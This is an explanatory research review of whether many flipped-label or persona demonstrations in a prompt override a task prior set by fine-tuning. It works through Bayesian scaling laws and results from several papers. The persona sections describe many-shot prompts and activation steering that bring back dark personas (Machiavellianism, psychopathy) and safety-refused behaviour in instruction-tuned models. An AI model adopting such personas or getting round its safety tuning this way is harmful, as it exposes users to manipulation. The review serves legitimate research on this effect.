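# Whether more in-context demonstrations override a task prior shifted by fine-tuning

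## What demonstrations and fine-tuning each do to a model's choice of task

In-context learning and fine-tuning are two ways to get a language model to perform a particular task. A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well. The result is a base model. To make it sort film reviews into good and bad, someone can train the weights further (fine-tuning) or leave them unchanged and put a few sorted reviews into the prompt (in-context learning). Usually the two methods favour the same task. The hard case is when fine-tuning favours one task and the prompt shows examples of another.

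*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes fine-tuning from in-context learning by whether the model's weights change. Fine-tuning updates the weights, typically using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In-context learning leaves them unchanged and changes the model's predictions through demonstrations (also called shots), which are example inputs paired with their outputs in the prompt. GPT-3, the model in that paper, could read about 2,000 tokens at once, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Olmo 3, an open model, can read up to 65,000 tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Longer prompts made room for many-shot prompting, which uses dozens to thousands of demonstrations.

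Developers tend to apply several kinds of fine-tuning one after another. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), measures how far the tuned model has raised each answer's probability relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, then adjusts the weights to increase the better answer's rise relative to the worse answer's. Olmo 3's base model went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check.

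All of this training affects which task the model infers from a prompt. A film review followed by "Label:" might call for the sentiment, the genre or a star rating. The task prior is the probability the model assigns to each possible task before it reads any demonstrations. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) represents the prior as a list of probabilities, one per task, that add up to one, and treats demonstrations as evidence that revises them. Researchers can't read these probabilities off the weights, so they study the model's predictions instead. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) looks at what the model predicts with no demonstrations, while Arora and colleagues infer the prior from how predictions change as demonstrations accumulate.

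### One prompt with three sets of labels

A sentiment classifier makes a convenient test case, because an experimenter can keep the reviews fixed and change only the labels.

| Text in the prompt | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm and funny from start to finish" | positive | negative | foo |
| "Two hours of my life wasted" | negative | positive | bar |
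| "The lead actor carries every scene" | positive | negative | foo |
| "I walked out before the end" (the query) | ? | ? | ? |
| Answer that fits the demonstrations | negative | positive | bar |

When demonstrations use ordinary labels, it is hard to tell from a correct answer whether the model learned the task from them or already knew it. The model could ignore which label goes with which review, notice only that the prompt contains film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", and rely on what it already knew about sentiment. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition and distinguish it from task learning, in which the model picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels. They isolated recognition by assigning the labels at random, and the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, still beat guessing by around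 10 points with eight demonstrations. The same difficulty appears in Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which tested the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. The model scored 90.4% with no demonstrations and 92.5% with eight correct ones, and about nine in ten of its predictions were the same both times.

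With arbitrary labels, the model has to learn the pairing from the prompt, because nothing in pretraining ties "foo" to enjoyment. Some prior knowledge still matters, since the model must identify sentiment, rather than length or subject, as the difference between the foo reviews and the bar reviews. Supposedly meaningless labels can also favor one class. Pan and colleagues found that "0" leans towards negative, so they randomly reassigned the labels for every prompt.

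With flipped labels, the demonstrations contradict the model's prior. If the model then answers "positive" to "I walked out before the end", the demonstrations have overridden the prior. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones, as expected if the prior helps with ordinary labels and interferes with flipped ones.

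*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes random labels, where the correct answer is still the true label, from flipped labels, where it is the new one. Random labels don't define a competing task, so a model that still predicts the true labels hasn't shown that it can resist one. Instructions in the prompt also matter. Krishna Kumar kept an instruction above the flipped demonstrations asking for each review's sentiment as POS or NEG. The demonstrations in that prompt contradict both the instruction and the ordinary meaning of the labels, which probably makes it a harder test than the bare list in the table.

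### Two ways to score an override

Published accuracies on flipped labels follow two opposite conventions, and a reader who misses this will take successes for failures.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the model's answers against the true labels, so a full override scores near 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every prediction, so the override was large but incomplete. *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) flipped the test labels too, so a full override scores near 100%. Kossen and colleagues also score against the replacement labels.

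When a task has two labels, the percentage of answers matching the flipped label is 100 minus the percentage matching the true label. Krishna Kumar reports both figures for the same runs. After eight flipped demonstrations on SST-2, 47.4% of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers matched the true label and 52.6% matched the flipped one. This subtraction doesn't work with three labels. On MNLI, where the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, 58.9% of answers matched the true label and 27.0% matched the demonstrated one. The other 14% were the third label.

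Under both conventions, accuracy of around 50% on a two-label task is guessing level and does not show an override. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues treat a fall to that level as removal of the prior, and call the prior overridden only when accuracy falls well below it. Accuracy for all the GPT-3 models they tested fell only to guessing level.

The "semantic override rate" in Krishna Kumar should be disregarded because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. These labels always differ, so the reported rate of zero would be the same for any model. The 52.6% figure is informative because it shows that the model had switched about halfway to the flipped labels after eight demonstrations, the most that study used.

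### The learning curve

A score at eight demonstrations is one point on a learning curve, which plots the probability or accuracy of the demonstrated answer against the number of demonstrations. In many-shot prompts, the probability usually rises slowly at first, then quickly as it passes 0.5, and then flattens out (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*). The curve's starting point reflects the task prior, and the level at which it stops rising is its ceiling.

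Kossen and colleagues needed only one pass through a prompt to measure how a model's predictions change with the number of demonstrations. A model that reads a prompt with 50 demonstrations predicts every token, including the 50 labels, from the tokens before it. They collected the probabilities at the label positions, which gave them the model's prediction after no demonstrations, after one, after two and so on.

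Kossen and colleagues also recorded probabilities, which can reveal changes that accuracy misses. Accuracy depends only on which label is most probable. Suppose that on a flipped prompt the demonstrated label's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.45. Accuracy stays at zero, so the demonstrations appear to do nothing. But the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, rise from −3.9 to −0.2, close to the value of zero at which the labels are equally likely. Similarly, accuracy stays at 100% when the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.99. In their runs with ordinary labels, accuracy levelled off early while the probabilities kept improving. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that learning has stopped.

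The probability a model gives a label can differ from the probability it gives a task. A model that assigns all its probability to the flipped task will still split its probability between the labels when a review is lukewarm. Arora and colleagues therefore estimate the prior over tasks separately from the probability that each task gives to its own examples. Fine-tuning could change either, and much of the disagreement about overrides is about which one it changes.

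### Telling fine-tuning apart from pretraining

A flipped-label test contradicts everything the model has learned about the words "positive" and "negative", much of it from pretraining. If a fine-tuned model still calls bad reviews "negative" after a hundred flipped demonstrations, fine-tuning might be the cause, but the base model might equally have done the same. To measure how much is due to fine-tuning, researchers have to run the same test on the tuned model and its own base model, or control the fine-tuning and test before and after.

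*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tests Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on prompts with twelve demonstrations, each prompt once with ordinary labels and once with the labels flipped. It measures the margin by which the model favors the demonstrated answer over the other one, in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of log-odds (2 nats is a factor of about seven in the odds). Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, ordinary minus flipped, is the part that follows what the words mean. The flipped margin is therefore the first part minus the second, which gives the bottom row here.

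| Qwen3-4B, in nats | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Part that follows the demonstrations | 2.87 | 7.30 |
| Part that follows word meaning | 2.52 | 6.75 |
| Margin on flipped labels | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The base model was already close to a tie on flipped labels. Post-training multiplied both parts by about 2.5 and barely changed the balance between them, although Gao and Gao had predicted that only the word-meaning part would grow. Someone who tested only the tuned model would find a strong reliance on word meaning and a near tie on flipped labels, and could easily attribute both to tuning.

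That result comes from one small model at one number of demonstrations, and other pairs of base and tuned models behave differently. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, and found the tuned version less able to follow flipped labels. They chose not to compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT because they could not establish that instruction tuning was the only difference. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on other judgments and found that the direction of the change depends on the question. On average, post-training made the models worse at telling human from AI writing, but it corrected several models' poor answers about whether negated statements are true.

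A base model can't always be compared with its fine-tuned version, because some developers never release the base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note about Qwen 3 32B. Even when the base model is available, it may already have been trained on the kind of data used in fine-tuning. Olmo 3's base training deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning, so comparing the base model with its tuned versions will miss any effect that material had already had on the task prior.

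Prompt format can also bias the comparison, in either direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format that tuned models expect. Giving each model its own format avoids that, but then the prompts differ as well as the weights. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used identical prompts for both kinds of model. Its authors worried that this was unfair to the tuned models, so they reran those with questions in each model's native format. Testing both models in a plain format, and the tuned one in its chat format too, would at least show how much of a difference comes from the chat format.

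Controlled fine-tuning avoids most of this. Arora and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on artificial sequences drawn equally from five random processes, so they knew what the prior should be before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned on one process only, in amounts from 1% to 100% of the pretraining data, and measured learning from demonstrations of all five. This setup is less realistic because the sequences are not language and have no word meanings to overcome, so they also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Bigelow and colleagues included a flipped-label sentiment task with up to 128 demonstrations, but they tested only instruction-tuned models, so their curves show how demonstrations fare against the whole prior but not how much of that prior comes from tuning.

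There are three competing explanations for results like these. The first is that fine-tuning only changes the relative probabilities of tasks the model already knows, so enough demonstrations will bring back a task it made improbable. The second is that demonstrations partly reverse the effect of fine-tuning, but adding more never fully overrides it. The third is that strong fine-tuning damages the model's ability to learn from demonstrations at all, and adding more cannot make up for the loss.

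## The view that fine-tuning only shifts the odds between tasks

The first and simplest explanation is that a model fine-tuned on thousands of ordinarily labelled reviews can still label them the other way round, but assigns that task a very low prior probability. Each flipped demonstration adds evidence for that task, while the prior stays fixed. On this view, enough demonstrations would override the prior, and the only practical obstacle is the length of the prompt.

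### How demonstrations outweigh a prior

Suppose a model considers only two tasks, ordinary labels and flipped labels. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, takes its simplest form with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(demonstrations if flipped) / P(demonstrations if ordinary)

The odds are the probability of the flipped task divided by the probability of the ordinary one. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the flipped task predicts the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are independent of one another once the task is fixed, each has its own likelihood ratio, and the ratio for the whole prompt is their product. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

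log-odds after n demonstrations = prior log-odds + n × evidence per demonstration

The evidence from each demonstration is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If the flipped task gives each demonstrated label a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary task gives it 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 4. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds in favor of the flipped task by 4, which adds about 1.39 to the log-odds.

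With a prior of 1 in 100, the flipped task starts at odds of 1 to 99. It takes four demonstrations to make it more likely than not, because three multiply the odds by only 64 and four multiply them by 256. With a prior of 1 in a million, it takes ten demonstrations, which multiply the odds by 1,048,576, just over the 999,999 needed.

| Flipped demonstrations | Probability of flipped task, prior 1 in 100 | Probability of flipped task, prior 1 in a million |
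|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.0016% |
| 4 | 72% | 0.026% |
| 6 | 98% | 0.41% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 51% |
| 12 | over 99.99% | 94% |

The main argument for optimism is that only six more demonstrations can offset a ten-thousandfold drop in the task's prior probability. Each extra example in the prompt offsets a fourfold drop.

The result depends heavily on the evidence term. If the two tasks gave the demonstrated label probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it would take 23 demonstrations to outweigh the 1-in-100 prior and 69 to outweigh the 1-in-a-million prior. If they gave it equal probabilities, no number of demonstrations would be enough. Noise in the demonstrations also weakens the evidence, but less severely. If the likelihood ratio is 4 but one demonstration in five carries the ordinary label, the average evidence per demonstration falls from 1.39 to 0.83,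 and outweighing the two priors takes about 6 and 17 demonstrations. Enough demonstrations will therefore always override the prior only if it is above zero and the evidence keeps accumulating. Fine-tuning could prevent an override by removing the evidence, but would only delay one if it lowered the prior without reducing it to zero.

The table gives task probabilities rather than label probabilities. In the example, a model that assigns probability 1 to the flipped task still assigns only 0.8 to the flipped label. The learning curve for that label starts at 0.206, passes 0.5 when the two tasks are equally probable, and levels off at 0.8. A curve that levels off below 100% is therefore compatible with a complete change of task.

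There is some reason to expect fine-tuning to act mostly on the prior. A tuning set for ordinary sentiment contains no flipped examples, so it doesn't directly teach the model anything false about flipping labels. Arora and colleagues suggest that the amount of computation matters too, since developers use far less for instruction tuning than for pretraining. More direct evidence comes from *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), which compared three tasks where a model's habitual outputs interfere with the right answer and two where they probably don't. Light fine-tuning helped much more on the first three. Before tuning, accuracy on a counting task spiked when the correct answer was a common number, and tuning removed these spikes. But the prior in that study covers outputs, such as common numbers, and a prior over tasks may behave differently. Tuning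 also improved the other two tasks somewhat, so it did more than remove a prior.

### A scaling law with a term for the prior

Arora and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a formula for the whole learning curve. They call it a Bayesian scaling law, and for two competing tasks it gives the expected probability of the demonstrated answer after n demonstrations:

p(n) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

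- ρ₊ is the prior probability of the demonstrated task, and ρ₋ is the prior probability of the alternative.
- P₊ is the probability that the demonstrated task gives to its own examples, and P₋ is the probability that the alternative gives to those same examples.
- K is the efficiency of in-context learning. At K = 1 each demonstration counts as one full Bayesian update, and at K = 0.5 it takes two demonstrations to make one.

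The formula is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the probability of each task given the demonstrations. With K = 1, P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.2 and ρ₊ = 0.01, it reproduces the worked example, in which the demonstrated answer has a probability of 0.206 with no demonstrations and 0.63 after four, and approaches 0.8 as more are added. The log-odds between the tasks are log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn × log(P₊/P₋), so each demonstration adds K × log(P₊/P₋).

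The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, although real ones differ. K partly corrects for this. Bayes' rule would apply one update per example, but a language model reads each example token by token, and some examples are more informative than others.

The researchers tested the law on their small models of artificial sequences, whose true prior they knew. The sequences come from GINC (Generative In-Context Learning), a data set designed by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues. Five random processes generate the sequences, and each process serves as a task. Each is a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. The processes share a vocabulary of 50 tokens but have different probabilities. A demonstration is a run of 3 to 10 tokens from one process, followed by a separator. The researchers gave the models, which use the GPT-2 design, prompts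 whose demonstrations all came from the same process, and recorded the probability of each demonstration's last token. Models with one or two layers did not learn from demonstrations, so the results come from models with 3 to 16 layers.

The fitted terms behaved roughly as their names suggest. The fitted priors were noisy but close to equal across the five processes, as they should be after training on an equal mixture. This is probably the best evidence that the law measures a real prior, because the researchers could check the fitted values against the known training mixture. K tended to rise with longer demonstrations, which carry more information.

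How well the Bayesian law fits is weaker evidence. It was compared with a power law, in which the error shrinks as a fixed power of the number of demonstrations, and an S-shaped logistic curve, neither of which contains a prior over tasks. When the laws were fitted to the whole learning curve, the logistic curve had the lowest average error (root-mean-square error divided by the average of the true values), at 0.0268, against 0.0274 for the power law and 0.0279 for the Bayesian law. When they were fitted to the first 5% of each curve and tested on the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 0.0493, against 0.0621 for the power law and 0.0814 for the logistic curve.

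That lead disappears quickly as the laws get more data, as the averages over the five model sizes show:

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The version of the law in the table assumes that, for each process, the alternatives share a single value of P₋. Without that assumption, the law has about twice as many terms to fit, and its error when extrapolating from 5% of the curve rises to 0.182, the worst of any law tested. So the Bayesian form seems to help when there is little data, as long as it has few terms to fit.

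On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the laws again fit about equally well. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law. Arora and colleagues therefore accept that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it. The advantage of the Bayesian law is that its terms have meanings, so a researcher can fit it before and after fine-tuning and see which terms changed.

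### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

They fitted the law to the base Llama 3.1 8B model and to its instruction-tuned version, Instruct. Three of their tests used personas that developers try to train out of models: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each demonstration consists of a question about whether the model would say a given statement, followed by the yes or no answer the persona would give. The model has to infer the persona and answer the next question as that persona would.

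Arora and colleagues found that the Instruct model started with a lower prior on all three personas than the Base model. As demonstrations accumulated, the probability of the persona rose in both models until it levelled off near its maximum. They found the same pattern with requests that safety training teaches models to refuse. On GINC, small amounts of supervised fine-tuning also changed the fitted prior much more than they changed the model's knowledge of each task. They concluded that instruction tuning changes only the prior over tasks, not task knowledge.

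The first half of that conclusion is stronger than their fits support, because K and P₊ changed as well as the prior. K was lower in Instruct than in Base for every persona: 0.067 against 0.160 for Machiavellianism, 0.026 against 0.109 for narcissism and 0.064 against 0.155 for psychopathy. P₊, the probability that a persona assigns to its own answers, rose from 0.53–0.63 in Base to 0.98–1.00 in Instruct.

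The evidence per demonstration depends on both K and the logarithm of P₊/P₋, so a model with a lower K can still learn well from demonstrations. The logarithm can grow a great deal when a model becomes surer of how each persona answers. The measured curves suggest that this growth more than made up for the fall in K, since Instruct learned better from demonstrations overall than Base on everything except the safety test. Gao and Gao's measurements on Qwen3-4B also fit this pattern, since post-training strengthened both the effect of the demonstrations and the effect of word meaning.

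The comparison supports the part of the view that matters most for overrides. Instruction tuning made the personas less likely at the start, but the model kept its knowledge of them, and demonstrations brought them back. The comparison doesn't support the stronger claim that tuning changes only one term. It also covers only one pair of models, and the persona tests require only yes-or-no answers. A model might not retain a task that requires a skill as well after tuning.

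### Demonstrations that count for less as the prompt grows

In the simple derivation, the hundredth demonstration adds as much evidence as the first. Real learning curves tend to rise more slowly than that. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations, N:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the overall strength of the evidence, and α sets how fast its growth slows. They assume that each label that contradicts a task lowers that task's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All the demonstrations match the target persona, so only the alternative's log-likelihood falls. They then use an earlier finding that the improvement from further examples follows a power law. If the Nth demonstration adds evidence in proportion to N^(−α), the total after N demonstrations grows in proportion to N^(1−α). When α is zero, this reduces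 to the simple derivation.

(One equation in the paper puts a minus sign in front of both terms, which would make the persona less probable as demonstrations accumulate. The form above follows the paper's final model.)

Discounting greatly increases the number of demonstrations needed to overcome a small prior. If γ is 1.39, as in the worked example, and α is 0.5, so that evidence grows with the square root of N, the 1-in-100 prior takes 11 demonstrations instead of 4, and the 1-in-a-million prior takes 100 instead of 10. As long as α is below 1, the total evidence still grows without limit, so the demonstrated task eventually becomes the more probable one. Because the probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, the learning curve starts slowly, rises rapidly and then flattens when plotted against N^(1−α).

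Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Three sets covered the dark personas that Arora and colleagues used, and the other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model can't succeed by always answering "yes". They averaged results over 100 random prompts at each of 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations.

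They also tried to change the prior without changing the evidence, using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a language model's internal activations while it reads. They built the vector from the difference between the language model's average activations on answers that matched the persona and answers that didn't. Their full model adds a term for this, a × m, where m is the strength of the steering and a is a constant. Steering towards the persona moved the learning curve to the left, so that the language model needed fewer demonstrations, and steering away moved it to the right, as a pure change of prior should.

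The predictive model was fitted to some steering strengths and tested on others. Its predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones across the five personas. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It fell to 0.87 for a separate group of personas that language models already favour. The same kind of curve also fitted a test with flipped sentiment labels, where the language model needed many more demonstrations.

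This is good evidence that a shift in the prior and an accumulation of evidence can add up, as the log-odds equation requires. It is weaker evidence on whether demonstrations usually override the prior. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas for which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations, so curves that levelled off early were unlikely to appear in the main results. The predictions were for averages over many prompts, and a high correlation is easier to get when the curves run from near zero to near one. Steering is also only a stand-in for fine-tuning. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it can show what a change in the prior would look like but not whether fine-tuning is one. When steering was too strong, it stopped behaving like a change in the prior, and the model's answers drifted towards chance however many demonstrations the prompt contained.

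### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

This view relies on Bayes' rule, which next-token training doesn't guarantee a model will follow. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this assumption. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. If it invents 25 more flips before predicting, those flips add no information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's average prediction over many repetitions would be the same with or without them. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner must have it when the order of the data is irrelevant.

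Falck and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B learn in context as a Bayesian learner would. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most of them stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, violations became more frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 showed clear violations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test written in words, about patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

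This rules out exact Bayesian learning in those settings, but it does less damage to the odds view, which only needs evidence to accumulate in roughly the right way. That is a weaker requirement than the martingale property. The longer tests also let small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance per step of straying from Bayesian behaviour has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, and Falck and colleagues mostly kept their tests short for that reason. In an override experiment, the researcher writes the demonstrations, so the model has no invented data to lead it astray.

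Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) make a similar reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that changing the order of the examples changes a model's predictions, which could not happen in an exact Bayesian learner. They found that after 256 examples of a random two-way outcome, predictions from Qwen2.5-7B were on average 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian ones, and those from Qwen2.5-14B were 0.011 bits worse. (A fair coin flip carries one bit, and the test mixed a 1% uniform guess into the models' predictions.) With four possible outcomes, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

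With 256 examples, however, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same prediction. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with a simpler method that sets each outcome's probability to its frequency so far. After four examples with four possible outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the simpler one. The models kept some probability for outcomes they had not yet seen, as a learner with a prior would.

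*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examined transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to learn from rewards in their input. They failed nearly all the martingale tests, and the failures remained after the researchers changed the network so that the order of the examples could not affect its output. Those networks are not general language models, but the result makes it harder to attribute every departure from Bayes' rule to order effects.

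A model that updates in the right direction, but by more or less than Bayes' rule prescribes, would still override its prior eventually, after fewer or more demonstrations. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this kind in seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, that were shown 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones often became too confident. On this evidence, a large model might abandon its prior sooner than Bayes' rule would predict.

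The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the view. The models saw 50 film ratings from a user of one of four types, and had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve to match. The scaling law assumes that once a task becomes probable, the model answers according to it. If a model recognized the flipped task but didn't use it, its answers would look like those of a model whose prior the demonstrations had not overridden.

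The learning curves in the override experiments may understate how well a current reasoning model can weigh demonstrations against its prior, because they come from the probability of a label immediately after the prompt, with no reasoning in between. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' updated beliefs over competing hypotheses with the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes. Models generally violated the rule, but those that could reason at length before answering did far better, and when they could also run code, they came close to following it even on problems with no exact solution. A reasoning model in the override experiments would still have to treat the labels as evidence.

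The most serious difficulty comes from a study by Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), who broadly favour the Bayesian account. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* reports that all the models tested began with a bias towards heads. Telling the base models in words that the coin was unfair barely changed their predictions, but showing them flips did. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors and little of it to bad updating, which fits the odds view.

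The models gave old coin flips less weight than new ones. Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount factor to each model, which is the fraction of a flip's weight that remains after each new flip. With a factor of 1, old flips would keep their full weight. Llama 3.1 8B had a factor of 0.88, and its Instruct version had 0.47. Instruction tuning also lowered the factor in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.49 to 0.31, but raised it in Mistral 7B, from 0.69 to 0.91. If these figures are right, tuning changes how models accumulate evidence as well as the prior they start from.

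This discounting is harsher than in Bigelow and colleagues' model, where later demonstrations add less and less but the total keeps growing. With a fixed discount factor, the total has a limit because old evidence eventually fades as fast as new evidence arrives. That limit is 1/(1 − factor) flips' worth of evidence, or about 8.4 flips for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9 for Instruct.

Whether forgetting prevents an override depends on what the model forgets. In the formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the prior fades along with the old coin flips, so recent evidence eventually outweighs it. A prior that fine-tuning has built into the weights might instead apply in full to every prediction. If so, at a likelihood ratio of 4 per demonstration, 1.9 demonstrations' worth of evidence would multiply the odds by about 13. A task with a prior of 1 in 100 would rise to a probability of about 12% and stay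 there, however long the prompt. A model could therefore learn from every example it reads and still never change its answer. These figures may not carry over to real demonstrations, because the discount factors come from sequences in which the coin's bias changed halfway through, and flips are much simpler than labelled reviews.

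## The view that demonstrations stall before a full override

Demonstrations could shift a model towards a new task without fully overriding its prior if their combined influence has a limit while the prior applies in full to every prediction. The learning curve would rise, then level off before the override was complete. The shortfall may be in accuracy, with the model still giving many of the old answers, or only in confidence, with the model giving the new answers less confidently than it gives ordinary ones. Experiments show a shortfall in confidence more consistently than one in accuracy.

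### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

The view dates from 2023, when Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, and each data set supplied 100 test items. With all the demonstration labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy on the true labels fell as low as 31%, well below chance. Flan-PaLM's did not fall below chance at any size.

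With "foo" and "bar" as labels, by contrast, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched PaLM-62B. Instruction tuning had apparently made the small model better at learning arbitrary labels from demonstrations but worse at adopting flipped ones.

Both results can hold because arbitrary labels have no meaning to oppose the demonstrations, so performance on them depends only on the pull of the demonstrations. Performance on flipped labels depends on that pull minus the pull of word meaning. Suppose tuning raises the pull of the demonstrations from 3 nats to 5, and the pull of word meaning from 2 to 6. The margin on arbitrary labels then rises from 3 to 5, while the margin on flipped labels falls from 1 to −1. In Qwen3-4B, the two pulls grew by about the same factor, which is why its flipped margin barely moved. In PaLM, the pull of word meaning seems to have grown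 more. One likely reason is that instruction tuning uses ordinary labels, which reward a model for relying on their meaning (symbol tuning uses arbitrary labels to remove that shortcut).

The 9.6-point average combines very different results across tasks. Flan-PaLM-8B did 28 points better than PaLM-8B on SST-2 but 23 points worse on SUBJ, where the model must tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Instruction tuning also doesn't always prevent an override. The model text-davinci-002, which Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues list among OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, reversed most of its answers when they flipped every label. Without a matching base model, the result can't show whether tuning made the flip harder.

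The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers used the same number of demonstrations per class throughout the flipped-label test, and varied that number only for arbitrary labels. Flan-PaLM may therefore have failed to score below random guessing because the effect of demonstrations had levelled off, or because it was still growing and more demonstrations were needed.

### Eight smaller models with up to eight demonstrations

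*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* makes the strongest claim for this view. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using one, two, four and eight demonstrations with flipped labels. The "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for every model and task. Kumar concludes that prompting with a few examples cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size.

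The formula always gives zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. The paper's introduction describes a more sensible measure, the share of answers that are correct under the flipped mapping.

The raw accuracies give that share. For SST-2, it was as follows:

| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
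| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, instruct | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruct | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruct | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |

None of these models came close to a full override, but all eight were still moving towards the flipped labels when the experiment ended, so the results don't show a stall. The base LLaMA model moved 29 points between four and eight demonstrations, its largest gain.

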